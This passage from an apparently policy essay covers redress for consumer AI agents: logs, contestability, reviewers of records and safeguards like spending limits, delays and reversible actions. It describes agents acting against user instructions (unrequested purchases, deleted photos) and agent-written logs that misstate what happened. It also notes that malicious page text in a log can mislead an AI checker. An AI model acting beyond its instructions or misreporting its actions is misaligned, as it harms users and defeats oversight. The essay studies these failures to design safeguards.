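The effect of a warning seemed to wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault, though these numbers are small. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the fault (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). Few shoppers would spend ten minutes checking a $30 purchase that they had delegated to save time.

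### Undoing and challenging an action

So the first two abilities are weak even among people with technical training. There is less evidence about the other two. Shi and DiFranzo found clear accounts of recovery in two of 63 public documents, and of a way to challenge an action in one.

They searched academic databases, technical documentation, engineering notes and institutional reports. To qualify, a document had to describe a system that did more than produce text in a single exchange, in enough detail to judge at least two of its controls. They included 46 research papers and 17 other sources. One researcher then marked each control as present, partial, unclear or absent.

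Recovery counted as "present" only if the document explained how someone could undo, pause, compensate for or repair an effect in the outside world. Retrying a failed task didn't count. Another 38 documents partially described recovery, and 28 partially described a way to challenge an action. Many mentioned human review or rollback without making clear when it happened or which effects it could reverse. The only clear account of how to challenge an action came from a general framework for designing AI, not from a document about an agent.

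Shi and DiFranzo's sample supports conclusions only about what the public literature explains. They counted documents, not products, and several documents may describe similar systems, so the count doesn't show that only two agents in 63 can undo their mistakes. A research paper about how well an agent uses a browser would not necessarily describe a refund procedure, even if one existed. Nobody independently checked the coding of the documents.

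*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), a general framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, argues that people should be able to challenge a system throughout its life. It lists five features that make this possible: built-in safeguards, interactive control, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people or third parties examine the system. Explanations alone are not enough, because a shirt buyer who gets a perfect explanation but no review still has to pay for the shirt.

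A contestable purchase by an agent might have a "this is wrong" button beside the order. Pressing it would preserve the relevant part of the log and send the case to an employee who can refund the purchase. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each consequential action an identifier, so that a person can challenge it without access to the whole log. This would help people who never used the agent. If somebody's agent cancels a shared booking, the other traveller has no chat to search and may not know that software was involved.

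### Do fuller logs help users or providers?

More logging can leave users worse off. Shi and DiFranzo warn that records can become a substitute for responsibility. A provider could hand over a log of 400 steps and say that the user had every chance to check it. The user would then have to find the error after the agent had acted, in records designed for engineers. The experiments support this concern, since people miss errors in logs even when asked to look for them. Fuller logs also expose more of the user's private life.

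Users can rely on experts to read the log. Airline passengers can't interpret a flight recorder, but accident investigators can, and airlines know that they will. In the Horizon cases, the subpostmasters needed experts to make use of Fujitsu's error log.

This reply is convincing only if someone competent gets the records. A law that gave users a huge file and nobody to read it might help providers more than users. Legislators should therefore require providers to keep the log, but should not let a user lose a claim for failing to read it.

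### Who could read the records for the user?

| Reader | Access | Incentive | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI run by the provider | Everything the provider logs | The provider wants few interruptions and few refunds | Shares the agent's blind spots |
| AI chosen by the user | Whatever the user can export | Depends on who sells it | Takes a gap in the export for a gap in events, or obeys malicious text in the log |
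| Ombudsman | Whatever it can require from the company | Neutral, but has many cases to close | Trusts a tidy log |
| Consumer body | Test accounts and records users donate | Needs consumers' trust, but may need companies' cooperation | Misses faults that its tests don't trigger |
| Auditor | Broad, under a contract | The provider usually chooses and pays it | Checks procedures and misses rare faults |
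| Regulator | Can compel records | Depends on its budget and political priorities | Acts late and on few cases |

Only an AI is cheap enough to read the records in a $30 dispute. It seems better at spotting unrequested actions than at finding the cause of a failure. Yan's AI reviewer identified every unrequested action when it had the task and a description of each action, but automated tracing still often misses the step that caused a failure. An AI could therefore tell the shirt buyer that the order contradicted the instruction, but its explanation of why that happened would be less trustworthy.

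AI checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 is wrong, and a checker flags 90% of the wrong purchases and 1% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 purchases, it would flag 90 wrong ones and 999 correct ones. About 11 in 12 alarms would be false, and users would soon learn to dismiss them. The same checker would be far more useful for reviewing complaints. If one complaint in five were justified, then out of 1,000 complaints it would flag 180 of the 200 justified ones and eight of the 800 unjustified ones.

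It also matters whether the checker is independent of the agent, because a checker that uses the same model and reads the same page may make the same mistake. Shi and DiFranzo found a clear account of an independent checker in only four documents. A user could paste an exported log into another company's assistant, but if a malicious page misled the agent, the log might contain that page's text, which could mislead the second assistant too.

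An ombudsman would suit larger disputes, such as the $900 payment. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, can require a company to produce documents, and can take a refusal into account when it decides. Its decision binds the company if the consumer accepts it. But it covers banks and payment firms, not companies that only offer an agent, so it might examine the payment but not the instruction behind it. Parliament could extend the ombudsman's powers to agent providers. The ombudsman's staff would need training, or they might accept a log line such as "user approved purchase" as readily as courts accepted Horizon's figures. If they handled hundreds of complaints about the same agent, they could also learn which log entries tend to be wrong.

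Consumer bodies can test agents before anyone has a dispute. *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, from Consumer Reports, sets out nine principles for financial products that use AI, each with criteria and test procedures. The principles include keeping the consumer in control, making someone responsible for mistakes and putting the consumer's interests before the company's. Testers could give each agent 1,000 shopping tasks, tell it not to buy, and publish how often it bought anyway. The shirt buyer could use that figure to show that the mistake was a known fault, although it wouldn't prove what happened in the disputed purchase.

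There is some demand for such tests. In the organisation's survey of more than 4,000 American adults, about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, and 15% were comfortable with one applying for credit.

Consumer Reports also works with the companies it might test. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa took part in a workshop it held with Stanford, according to its *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. The participants discussed how consumers could authorise agents and how AI "judges" could evaluate them. Working with the companies probably makes the tests more realistic, since they know how their agents work. It also gives Consumer Reports some reason to soften its criticism, so it should publish its methods and results in full.

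Auditors can see records that outside testers can't, but rare faults are easy to miss in a sample. If an agent ignores an instruction once in 1,000 tasks, an auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen logs has only a 26% chance of finding even one example:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

Reading 3,000 logs would raise the chance to about 95%. Starting with the logs of users who had complained would take less work, but the provider would have to hand over its complaint records.

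Regulators can force a company to hand over those records and can punish it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. But a regulator will rarely investigate a dispute over one shirt. It would probably be most useful to have an AI sort complaints and an ombudsman take the disputed ones and report repeated faults to the regulator.

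### Safeguards that don't require anyone to read a log

Preventing bad actions may work better than teaching users to correct them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use computers. In that comparison, the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

The table shows how four safeguards would have worked in the disputes over the shirt, the $900 bill, the $31,000 sponsorship and an agent that deleted every family photo.

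| Safeguard | Shirt | Bill | Sponsorship | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 limit on each payment | No help | Prevents it | Helps only if it also covers promises to pay | No help |
| One-day delay, with a notice | Prevents it if the user reads the notice | Same | Same | Same |
| Reversible action | Works if the shop takes returns | Difficult once the money has gone | Only if the other side agrees | Works if deleted files stay recoverable |
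| Plain-language receipt | Prompts a quick return | Prompts a quick report to the bank | Reveals the deal, perhaps too late | Reveals the loss while a backup still exists |

**Spending limits** work even while the user is asleep, if the bank or card company enforces them. A limit typed into the chat is just another instruction the agent might ignore, and it doesn't bind anyone else, as happened to the cardholder in *Martin v. American Express*. Small purchases can add up even under a per-purchase limit, so a monthly limit is necessary too. Users might not set limits themselves, since 31 of the 35 people in Yan's rule-setting group chose "ask" for spending. Providers should start with a low limit and let users raise it.

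**Delays** give the user time to object before an action takes effect, but they are a nuisance when the price may rise or tickets may sell out in the meantime. For flights, a short right to cancel can also give the user time to catch a mistake. US rules generally require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours or to allow free cancellation within that time, when a passenger books directly at least a week ahead. In Wagman's example of flights for the wrong weekend, the family could have used this right if they had noticed the mistake the same day.

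Making actions reversible is the best protection for files. An agent that moves photos to a recycle bin for 30 days does far less harm than one that erases them. But undoing a step doesn't always undo its effects. Deleting a sent email from the user's account, for example, doesn't delete the recipient's copy. Shi and DiFranzo sensibly suggest that the harder an action is to repair, the stronger the checks before it should be.

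An agent could therefore ask for approval only before actions that nobody can reverse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends explicit checks before consequential actions, perhaps with several options instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents took were irreversible. That estimate came from the company's own model, and nearly half of the actions were software work. Shopping agents would probably have to ask more often, but still much less often than at every step.

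A provider should build **receipts** from the shop's order and the payment record, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake, as the log of the pizza order did. The shirt buyer's receipt might read: "Ordered: one shirt, $28. Cancel free until 6 p.m. tomorrow." It should also quote the original instruction, so that the buyer sees "do not buy it" directly above the order.

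All four safeguards fail against some mistakes. If an agent emails a user's medical history to the wrong person, no money moves, the recipient may read it at once, and a receipt only confirms the damage. A delay would help if the user saw the notice in time. Otherwise the user needs redress, and someone must read the log to find out whether the address came from the user, the agent or a malicious message.
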